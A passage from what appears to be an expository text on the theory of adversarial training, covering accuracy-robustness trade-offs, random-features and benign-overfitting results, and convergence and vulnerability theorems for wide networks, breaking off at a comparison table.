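Classical statistics fixes the number of coordinates $d$ and lets the number of examples $n$ grow, so every weight eventually becomes accurate. In the proportional limit, both grow while the ratio $n/d$ stays fixed. Each weight stays noisy however large $n$ and $d$ become, but the noise averages out in sums over all coordinates, so quantities such as the length of the weight vector converge to predictable values.

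In the Gaussian model, robust error depends on the weights only through their alignment with $\mu$, their Euclidean length and their dual norm. It is difficult to predict these three numbers from a training problem that contains $n\times d$ random inputs.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, did so for a Euclidean budget in four steps.

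1. Replace the inner maximisation with its closed form for regression.
2. Rewrite the problem so that the data matrix $X$ appears only in a product $u\cdot Xz$. Here $z$ is the error in the weights, over which the problem minimises, and $u$ has one entry per example, over which it maximises.
3. Replace that product with $\|z\|\,g\cdot u+\|u\|\,h\cdot z$, where $g$ and $h$ are lists of independent standard normal numbers. A result called the convex Gaussian min-max theorem links the solutions of the two problems in the limit.
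4. Work out the best directions of $z$ and $u$ for given lengths, which leaves only the lengths and a few auxiliary numbers.

The result is a min-max problem in five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. Its predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 coordinates.

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2023) extended the method to classification in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, using eight numbers for a per-coordinate budget and nine for a Euclidean one. They credit Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi with similar results from about the same time, which cover a narrower range of correlations between coordinates but also include support vector machines.

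The shortest complete formula comes from Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. In their model the inputs are normal with mean zero, and the label is the sign of a true linear score plus noise. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable, their result is equivalent to

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi},\qquad \text{robust error}=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}+2\int_0^{t}\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\nu}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)\varphi(\nu)\,d\nu,$$

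$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)\,q}},\qquad t=\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{A}{q}}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\rho$, $\tau^2$ | Variance of the true score, and of the noise added to it |
| $q$ | Variance of the learned score |
| $m$ | Covariance of the learned score with the true score |
| $A$ | Square of the largest shift in the learned score per unit of attack budget |
| $\epsilon$ | Attack budget at test time |

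So $r$ is the correlation between the learned score and the noisy true score, and $t$ is the largest shift the attacker can cause in the learned score, measured in that score's standard deviations. The integral is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can make it get wrong. The values of $m$, $q$ and $A$ come from eight equations that depend on $n/d$, the loss, the weight penalty and the training budget.

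For a classifier with $r=0.9$ and $t=0.2$, the standard error is 14.4%. The attacker can cause errors on another 9.2% of inputs, so the robust error is 23.6%.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 1 in this example removes the standard error entirely. The share of inputs the attacker can flip rises from 9.2% to 15.9%, because the classifier now gets more of the inputs near its boundary right, but the robust error falls from 23.6% to 15.9%. Better alignment with the truth always lowers both errors if $t$ stays the same, so standard and robust accuracy conflict only when the weights that predict best are also easier to attack.

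If every coordinate has the same variance and the attacker can change the input equally in all directions, $t$ is the same for every linear classifier, and accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Tanner and colleagues proved that adversarial training then has little benefit when data are plentiful, because both errors differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times $d/n$, whatever the training budget.

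Accuracy and robustness conflict once coordinates differ in variance. A perturbation of a given size shifts a low-variance coordinate by more standard deviations, so the attacker gains more from any weight placed there. In calculations with one high-variance and one low-variance block, giving the low-variance block stronger protection during training raised standard error and reduced the share of inputs the attacker could flip, while robust error sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Protecting all coordinates equally worked well, because the same perturbation already affects the low-variance ones most.

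If the attack acts mainly along directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget makes it harmless with no more loss of accuracy than is unavoidable. Along directions that predict the label, robust error is lowest at a single intermediate training budget, which the trainer has to find by experiment.

In regression the conflict remains even when all coordinates are alike, because the size of the weights matters as well as their direction. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every optimal compromise is a shrunken copy of the true weights. With noise and signal both of variance 1 and a Euclidean attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

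| Weights | Mean squared error, no attack | Mean squared error, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| True weights × 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

No amount of data removes this trade-off. Adversarial training reaches the optimal compromises as $n/d$ grows, but it cannot go beyond them.

When examples are few, adversarial training can also improve standard accuracy, because it acts as regularisation. Javanmard and colleagues found that moderate training budgets lowered the standard error of regression when there were fewer examples than coordinates. At ten examples per coordinate, the benefit had almost disappeared, and larger budgets raised the error. Taheri and colleagues found a similar reversal in classification. They also found that the training budget with the lowest robust error was usually larger than the attack budget, and larger still when data were scarce. Their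 experiments on MNIST showed the same pattern.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave the best-known example of an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$.

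When $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign predicts the label with 99.997% accuracy. An attack of 0.08 per feature moves that mean to $-0.04y$, and accuracy drops to 0.003%. The reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, but changing it by 0.08 cannot flip its sign.

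Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier, linear or not, can have both advantages. If its standard error is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The bound holds because, after the attack, a positive input whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary negative input whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the first correctly must therefore mislabel the second. The first kind is $0.95/0.05=19$ times as common, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

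A support vector machine trained in the ordinary way on this distribution has more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both. These results assume unlimited data, so the loss of accuracy comes from the distribution, not from a shortage of examples.

Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust.

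Tsipras and colleagues also trained neural networks on subsets of different sizes, using Euclidean attacks. On small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy. The improvement disappeared with more data, and on the full data set adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. The benefit on small subsets was weaker for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The linear formulas predict the same reversal, so in this case they correctly predict the direction of the effect in networks that learn features.

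### Are real classes far enough apart?

The trade-off in this model exists because the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured how far each image is from the nearest training image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate.

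| Data set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two images can be perturbed to the same point only if they are at most twice the budget apart. All the measured distances are larger than that, except those involving a few duplicate or very noisy images that Yang and colleagues set aside.

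They then proved that enough separation between classes guarantees the existence of a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. Moving it by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

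The proof needs the distance to every possible member of a class, but the measurements cover only the images in the data set. In high dimensions this difference is large. In the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, two inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in some coordinate because of the noise. A sample the size of CIFAR-10 would therefore appear separated by about 25 times the required distance, even though no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They add that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these data sets.

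Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people label these images correctly and small perturbations rarely change their answers. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against concluding that a network can learn such a classifier from the available data. Whether a robust classifier exists and whether it can be learned were also separate questions in the Gaussian model.

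Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods. The robust networks produced by three methods were much more accurate on training data than on test data. On two data sets, adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved test accuracy with and without an attack. This fits the earlier finding that extra unlabelled images reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. At least part of the loss is therefore avoidable, although these experiments do not show that all of it is.

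### The measured accuracy cost

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. The most robust models on it, whose latest entries date from 2024, compare with ordinary models as follows:

| Data set and attack budget | AutoAttack accuracy of the most robust model | Its standard accuracy | Best standard accuracy of an ordinary model | Mean cost relative to a similar ordinary network |
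|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per coordinate | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per coordinate | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per coordinate | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares every robust model for each data set and budget with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. It only approximates the drop in accuracy caused by adversarial training. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary network with the same one. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also used extra training data. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks used their original training recipes, although improved ones exist. Better-matched ordinary networks could therefore show a larger drop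 in accuracy.

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is larger for the per-coordinate budget, which allows perturbations more than three times as long as the Euclidean budget does. The linear models predict a larger loss in this case, because a larger budget makes more of the useful features unsafe. The loss is also larger on CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. This fits both explanations of the trade-off, because finer distinctions may rely on weaker features and each class has only a tenth as many examples.

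Between 2019 and 2024, the gap between the mean standard accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models and the best ordinary accuracy shrank from about 25 points to 14. The robust mean rose from 62.56% to 77.35%, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. Better architectures and training explain at least some of the improvement, so the early figures overstated any unavoidable loss of accuracy. Bunzel also found two robust models that were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their matched ordinary networks, but none as accurate as the best ordinary model on its data set.

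### More random features, less robustness

In a linear model, adding parameters also adds input coordinates, so the effects of model size and dimension are hard to separate. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated them with a network whose first layer is random and never changes. The model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\sigma(w_\ell\cdot x),$$

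where training adjusts only the $N$ weights $\theta_\ell$. The attacker perturbs the input $x$ within a Euclidean budget, so each perturbation passes through the nonlinear features. The target is a linear function of $x$ plus noise, and $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportions.

To obtain an exact formula, Hassani and Javanmard first derived an asymptotic closed form for the worst perturbation. They then showed that a linear model on normally distributed features with the same correlations has the same robust error, and applied the Gaussian min-max theorem to that model. The predictions agreed well with the results of gradient descent at 100 coordinates and 300 examples.

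Without an attack, error peaks when $N=n$, where the model can just fit every training label, and then falls, which is the double descent seen in many large models. In the plotted cases, it was lowest with infinitely many features. Under attack, the best size is often finite. With three examples per coordinate, no label noise and attack budgets up to 0.5, robust error was lowest at some $N$ above $n$ and then rose as the model grew. In one plot, with a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per coordinate, robust error rose over the whole range of sizes.

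At budgets of 1 or more, trained models of every size did worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero. Such attacks are very strong for this target. At a budget of 1 without label noise, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 1, and the best linear predictor lowers that only to about 0.90, so the smaller budgets are a more informative test of model size.

The double-descent peak also shifts to larger $N$ in the random-features model as the attack budget grows, and Javanmard and colleagues found a similar shift in linear regression. A model with slightly more parameters than training examples can thus be past the peak under ordinary training but close to it under adversarial training.

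### Fitting noisy labels

Large models can also lose robustness when trained on unperturbed inputs. A model that fits noisy training labels exactly can still predict almost perfectly on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that such a model can still be extremely vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

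A regression has 1,000 examples and label noise of variance 1. One input coordinate carries the signal, and the other million, called the tail, contain only noise of standard deviation 0.001. The smallest weights that fit every label exactly include a multiple of each example's tail, which fits the noise in that example's label. Tails of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the multiple added for one example barely changes the predictions for the others.

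On a new input, the additions cause a mean squared error of only about $1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000=0.001$. But their total squared length is about 1,000, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can add at least $0.1^2\times1{,}000=10$ to the mean squared error by moving the input along them. If the true weights have length 1, the same attack changes the true function's value by at most 0.1, which is a squared error of 0.01.

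Hao and Zhang proved that, under the standard conditions for benign overfitting and with enough label noise, robust error grows without limit as the training set grows, while the excess error on unperturbed inputs goes to zero. Under further conditions, no ridge penalty makes both errors small. The harm disappears without label noise, because the minimum-norm exact fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm cannot exceed theirs. They proved similar results for two-layer networks in the lazy regime. These results concern ordinary training, so they explain why a large, accurate model may be fragile but do not predict how adversarial training would affect it.

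As More, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Order Matter*, Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness shows that fitting noisy data with a smooth function requires on the order of $nd$ parameters, many more than fitting it at all. With $N$ parameters, the function's steepest slope is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$. A linear model has only $d$ parameters, so this bound is about $\sqrt n$, or 32 in the example above, which is also the length of the fitted noise there. The bound is lower for larger models, but the law only rules out a smooth exact fit below a certain size and does not guarantee that training a larger model will find one. As Hassani and Javanmard point out, a robust model also need not fit its training labels exactly.

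### Size in trained networks

In practice, larger adversarially trained networks have tended to be more robust. In the CIFAR-10 studies that Zimmerli and colleagues review, robust accuracy rises with model size until it levels off. The leading RobustBench models are also large. The CIFAR-10 leader under the per-coordinate budget is a WideResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width, and the ImageNet leader is the transformer Swin-L. The leaderboard is weaker evidence than the studies, because large entries also tend to use better training methods and more data.

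The evidence on network width is mixed. According to Hassani and Javanmard, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that wider networks had better standard accuracy but often changed their answers more under attack. Robust accuracy depends on both, so it can rise or fall with width.

Still, the fixed-feature result is the opposite of what happens in the best image classifiers. This is probably because the model's target is linear, so a moderate number of random features can already represent it, and additional ones mainly help the model fit noise. In a network that learns its features, more parameters can also produce better features, a benefit the random-features model excludes because its features are fixed.

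## Convergence proofs for networks near their initial weights

A wide network in the lazy regime trains its hidden weights, unlike the random-features model, but its features stay almost fixed. Several theorems show that adversarial training in this regime reaches a very low robust loss, at least on the training examples. Another shows that if a network is close enough to its initial weights, a tiny perturbation to almost any input makes it fail. Both results can be true because the theorems allow the weights to move by different amounts and assume different initial outputs.

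### Training against an arbitrary attacker

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a very wide network reaches nearly the lowest robust training loss available near its initial weights. Their simplest case has one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

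where $\sigma$ is smooth. The output signs $a_r=\pm1$ stay fixed, and training changes only the hidden weights $w_r$, which start as standard normal numbers. The attacker can use any procedure that turns the current weights and a training input into a permitted perturbation, such as FGSM, PGD or an exact search.

The loss under such an attack may not even be continuous in the weights, because a small change in the weights can make the attack jump to a different perturbation. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the attacked examples fixed during each training step. At any fixed input, the loss is nearly convex in the weights:

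$$\ell(W')\;\ge\;\ell(W)+\nabla\ell(W)\cdot(W'-W)-\kappa.$$

A convex loss satisfies this with $\kappa=0$. Here $\kappa$ is proportional to $\|W'-W\|^2/\sqrt m$, so it vanishes as the network widens.

Let $W^\circ$ be the network with the lowest worst-case training loss within distance $R$ of the initial weights. Let $L_t(W)$ be the loss of a network $W$ on the examples attacked at step $t$, and $L_{\max}(W)$ its loss under the exact worst-case attack. The proof tracks the distance from the current weights $W_t$ to $W^\circ$.

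1. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the squared distance by $-2\eta\,\nabla L_t(W_t)\cdot(W_t-W^\circ)+\eta^2\|\nabla L_t(W_t)\|^2$.
2. By near-convexity, $\nabla L_t(W_t)\cdot(W_t-W^\circ)\ge L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^\circ)-\kappa$.
3. The attacker chose the perturbations to harm $W_t$. They cannot harm $W^\circ$ more than the worst-case attack on $W^\circ$ would, so $L_t(W^\circ)\le L_{\max}(W^\circ)$.
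4. The squared distance starts at no more than $R^2$ and cannot fall below zero. Adding up $T$ steps, with $G$ as the largest gradient length, therefore gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(W_t)\;\le\;L_{\max}(W^\circ)+\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\kappa.$$

With $R=10$, $G=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, the two middle terms add up to 0.1. Since the average loss is low, at least one network during training has a low loss, but it may not be the final one.

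This argument comes from online learning, the study of learners that face a new loss function in every round. The usual measure of success is regret, how much worse the learner does than the best single choice in hindsight. Here the attacker determines the loss function in each round, and the best single choice is $W^\circ$.

The left side of the bound measures loss under the training attack, while the right side uses the exact worst case. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only against the attack used in training. It would not be contradicted by a network that resists FGSM but has 0% accuracy under PGD, as happens after catastrophic overfitting.

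For deep networks with the usual ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, Gao and colleagues project each layer's weights back to within a fixed distance of their initial values after every update, which training does not normally do. They also need near-convexity at every input the attacker might choose, not only at the training examples. To get it, they rewrite a change in the input as an equivalent change in the first trained layer, then cover the sphere of inputs with closely spaced points. With $H$ trained layers and a target gap of $\beta$ above the best nearby loss, the required width is of order $R^9H^{16}/\beta^7$. For five trained layers, $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is more than $10^{18}$ units per layer, ignoring constants.

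The result that adversarial training reaches a low robust loss has these premises:

- The loss is convex in the network's score, and the network is wide enough for its linearisation to be accurate.
- The weights stay near their initial values. In the smooth case with one hidden layer, this needs no projection, because the weights can wander far from $W^\circ$ only if the loss has already come close to its target.
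- Inputs and attacked inputs have length 1, and the attacker cannot move two examples with different labels to the same point.
- Some network within distance $R$ has a low worst-case loss on the training examples.

Without the last premise, training could approach the best nearby loss and still end with a network that is not robust.

### Constructing a robust network nearby

Gao and colleagues assume that some function in the class defined by the initial kernel fits every label almost exactly at every permitted perturbation. A wide enough network can then approximate that function after its weights move a total distance $R$, which depends on the data, the perturbation budget and the target loss but not on the width.

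They prove the premise for one activation, the square of ReLU, under a mild condition on the data. The proof requires a width of order $\beta^{-(d+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for inputs with $d$ coordinates and a target loss of $\beta$. For a 784-pixel handwritten digit and a target loss of 0.1, this is about $10^{785}$ units.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the dependence on dimension from exponential to polynomial. Their proof covers ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer and needs no projection. Instead of assuming that a robust function exists, they build one from the $n$ training examples:

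$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

The polynomial $q$ is close to 1 when $x$ is within the Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ of $x_i$, and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training example. Such a polynomial exists if all training examples are at least $D$ apart and $D>2\epsilon$. Its degree is about $(24/s)\ln(48n/\beta)$, where $s=D(D-2\epsilon)$ measures the separation left after the attack. Zhang and colleagues then show that a linearised network can approximate $f^*$, and that the real network stays close to its linearisation at every input.

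The required width is polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\beta)^{1/s}$, so it is still exponential in $1/s$. With 50,000 examples, a target loss of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, $(n/\beta)^{1/s}$ is about 14,000 if the examples are 1.22 apart, which is typical of random points in their model. If the closest pair is 0.4 apart, it is about $10^{47}$. Zhang and colleagues measured distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that only a small fraction had a very close neighbour. A trainer could leave those images out and lose little accuracy.

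The function $f^*$ memorises the training examples. The same construction would fit random labels just as well, and its output is close to zero at inputs far from every training example. The theorem may therefore help explain why wide networks reach low robust training loss, but it gives no reason to expect robustness on new images.

Robust memorisation also needs a larger model than ordinary memorisation. Gao and colleagues proved that a class that can robustly fit any labels on any $n$ well-separated examples has a VC dimension of at least about $nd/2$. They place $d$ points in each of $n/2$ tight clusters. For any labelling of a cluster, one ball with the radius of the attack budget can cover the positive points, and a separate ball of the same size can cover the negative points. A model that robustly fits the centres of the two balls therefore labels all $d$ points correctly. Without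 an attack, some classes of networks with a VC dimension of only about $n\log n$ can fit any $n$ examples.

### Test error and early stopping

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) extended the analysis to new inputs. Li and Telgarsky allow noisy labels and almost any data distribution, so the lowest possible robust loss may be well above zero. They prove that adversarial training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to that minimum. The proof assumes that every training attack is the exact worst case, which no practical method guarantees.

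Their network multiplies its output by a small constant $c$. Training stops once the weights have moved a distance of about $2B$, where $B$ is large enough to reach a good reference network, and the trainer keeps the weights with the lowest robust training loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss on new inputs after $t$ steps exceeds the reference network's loss by at most

$$\frac{B^2}{\eta t}+\frac{cB\,(d+\sqrt{\epsilon m})}{\sqrt n}+\frac{cB^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}},$$

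when $\eta c^2$ is small. The terms account for limited training time, for the difference between training examples and new inputs, and for the error in the linearisation. A wider network lowers the linearisation error but raises the error on new inputs, unless there is no attack. The number of examples must therefore grow faster than the width.

Li and Telgarsky give one schedule that makes every term vanish, with $m=\sqrt n$, $c=n^{-1/6}$, $\eta=n^{1/6}$ and $t=n$. The reference distance $B$ then grows like $1/c$, and the linearisation term shrinks only like $n^{-1/36}$, so halving it takes about 70 billion times as much data. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so real training may converge much faster, but it guarantees little for data sets of realistic size.

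Early stopping keeps the weights close enough to their initial values for the linear analysis to apply. Li and Telgarsky point out that the theorem's stopping point probably comes much earlier than the one practitioners use to avoid robust overfitting. The theorem therefore does not explain why early stopping works in practice.

Li and Telgarsky also found that a nearly optimal robust loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal robust error. Suppose the input is $+1$ or $-1$, the label is random, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no model can do better. A model with a score of 0.01 at $+1$ and $-0.01$ at $-1$ has almost the lowest possible logistic loss, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. Moving its decision threshold from 0 to 0.02 restores the 50% error. Li and Telgarsky proved that choosing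 the best threshold solves this problem in general.

### One gradient step on a random network

The first negative results concerned untrained networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step along the gradient of the output usually flips the output's sign. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham had earlier proved this for many gradient steps, on ReLU networks with far fewer hidden units than input coordinates.

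For the one-hidden-layer network above, with ReLU units, standard normal weights and an input of length 1, three quantities determine how far the attacker has to move the input.

- **The output is of order 1.** Each $w_r\cdot x$ is a standard normal number. The output adds up $m$ terms with random signs and divides by $\sqrt m$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ at any width.
- **The input gradient is of order $\sqrt d$.** It is the sum of $a_rw_r$ over the active units, divided by $\sqrt m$. Each $w_r$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$ and half the units are active, so the gradient's length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$.
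- **The gradient is nearly constant over short distances.** A short step changes the sign of $w_r\cdot x$ for only a small share of units.

For 784 pixels, the gradient's length is about 20, so a step of about $0.71/20\approx0.04$ is typically enough to change the output's sign. In general, the step is of order $1/\sqrt d$ times the length of the input. For ReLU networks, a single direction, the sum of all the $a_rw_r$, works for every input. Bubeck and colleagues describe their result as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear in their inputs.

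Their proof for ReLU covers widths from about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$, leaving open the case of widths exponential in the dimension $d$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved for a wider range of activations that a perturbation can flip the sign of the network's output even as its length relative to the input's shrinks to zero.

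A network with random weights has not learned anything, so changing its answer does not turn a correct prediction into a mistake. These results matter for adversarial training only if the vulnerability remains after such training.

### The same step after lazy training

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that networks remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations when their weights move very little during training. They consider every ReLU network of width $m$ in which each hidden unit's weight vector is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its random initial value, where $C_0$ is a constant that does not grow with $m$ or the input dimension $d$. For any given input of length 1, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length order $1/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of the output for every network in this set.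 The result therefore covers adversarial training as well as ordinary training, provided the weights stay within this radius.

The proof shows that training cannot change the three quantities enough to matter. Moving a unit's weights by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes its value by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$. Summed over $m$ units and divided by $\sqrt m$, these changes alter the output by at most $C_0$, so it stays of order 1.

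The input gradient changes as the active units' weights move and as units switch on or off. The weight movement contributes at most $C_0$. A unit that switches contributes more than one that stays active, but only about $C_0\sqrt m$ units can switch, because the rest start too far from their switching point. With 100,000 units and $C_0=10$, about 3% can switch. The gradient therefore keeps a length of order $\sqrt d$, and a similar count shows that it stays nearly constant over a step of order $1/\sqrt d$.

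Almost every input is therefore vulnerable. If the attack fails on any given input with probability at most $p$, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is also at most $p$. The chance that this share exceeds 10% is then at most $10p$, so the robust error is at least 0.9 with probability at least $1-10p$. This holds for any distribution of unit-length inputs, and the 0.9 threshold is chosen for convenience.

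The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. If the constants are 1, the lower limit for MNIST's 784 pixels is about 8.8 million and the upper limit is about 140, so no width satisfies both. With these constants, a suitable width exists only when $d$ is at least about 3 million. The theorem as stated may therefore not apply to MNIST, which makes the experiments important evidence that the predicted behaviour is more general than the proof.

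Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using images reduced to between 25 and 784 pixels and networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units. They stopped ordinary training once any unit had moved more than $C_0/\sqrt m$. Every network had a test error below 1%. The shortest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts, and it grew when they raised $C_0$ from 10 to 40.

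They also ran adversarial training with PGD, projecting each unit's weights back inside the radius after every update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, accuracy under PGD dropped sharply to zero once the Euclidean budget exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size images. In another experiment with a budget of 0.2, accuracy under PGD was zero for small radii, but networks with a radius slightly above $25/\sqrt m$ could become completely robust to the attack.

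If this threshold keeps shrinking like $1/\sqrt m$, a wide enough network can cross it while its features hardly change, so the threshold does not show that robust networks have to learn new features. At a width of 1,000, a movement of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, which could switch up to 57% of the units on or off for a given image. At a width of 100,000, the movement is 0.079, which could switch at most 6% of the units.

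### What the initial output contributes

The negative theorem depends on the random function that the network computes before training. Gao and colleagues' network with one hidden layer has no such function, because they pair every hidden unit with another that has the same initial weights and the opposite output sign. The initial output and its gradient with respect to the input are therefore zero everywhere.

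A simple example shows how much this matters. Take a ReLU network with such twins, choose a direction $u$ of length 1, and add a small multiple $ku$ to the weights of each positive twin and subtract it from those of its negative twin. Each pair then contributes

$$\sigma\big((w+ku)\cdot x\big)-\sigma\big((w-ku)\cdot x\big)$$

to the output, before division by $\sqrt m$. ReLU never decreases, so this amount either has the same sign as $u\cdot x$ or is zero. The whole network therefore classifies inputs by the sign of $u\cdot x$, however small $k$ is. If the classes satisfy $u\cdot x\ge0.5$ and $u\cdot x\le-0.5$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.5 can change a correct answer. Lazy training can thus produce a perfectly robust classifier on such data, with even less weight movement than Wang and colleagues allow.

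Without the twins, the learned function has to outweigh the random one. Moving every unit by $C_0/\sqrt m$ in the best direction adds about $\tfrac12C_0\,(u\cdot x)$ to the output. On 784-pixel inputs with $u\cdot x=0.5$, an attack of length 0.2 can reduce this learned part to $0.15\,C_0$. The random part can subtract about 0.7 at the original input, and the attack raises this by about $0.2\times20=4$. The classifier is then robust only if $C_0$ exceeds about 31, similar to the 25 that Wang and colleagues observed. For a fixed attack length, the required $C_0$ grows like $\sqrt d$.

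Wang and colleagues suggest that their theorem may refute Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust network exists nearby. They mention the twins but think this difference may not matter. In the example above, it determines the outcome. Their theorem also fixes $C_0$ in advance, while Gao and colleagues let the distance $R$ be as large as the data require. The assumption can therefore hold, and Gao and colleagues prove it for one activation function. Wang and colleagues are right that a result about training loss does not establish robustness on new inputs, and that coming close to the best nearby loss helps little when that loss is high.

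The negative theorem's other restrictions matter less. Requiring inputs of length 1 barely limits the theorem, because scaling the input of a ReLU network without added constants by a positive number scales its output by the same number. The sign of the output therefore depends only on the input's direction, and for longer inputs the attacker's step grows in proportion to their length. As Wang and colleagues note, multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive number also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the theorem covers some networks whose weights have moved far from their initial values.

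Fixing the output weights does not seem essential either. If training changed each of them by up to $C/\sqrt m$, the output and the length of the input gradient would each change by at most about $0.4\,C$ in a wide network. Both changes are again small compared with the gradient's length, which is of order $\sqrt d$.

### Where the theorems conflict

The papers scale their networks differently, so the table converts each hidden unit's movement to a common scale on which its initial weights are standard normal. It gives budgets for inputs of length 1. Where a theorem limits only the total movement, the table assumes that all units move by the same amount.

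| Theorem | Output before training | Movement of each hidden unit | Width | Attack budget |
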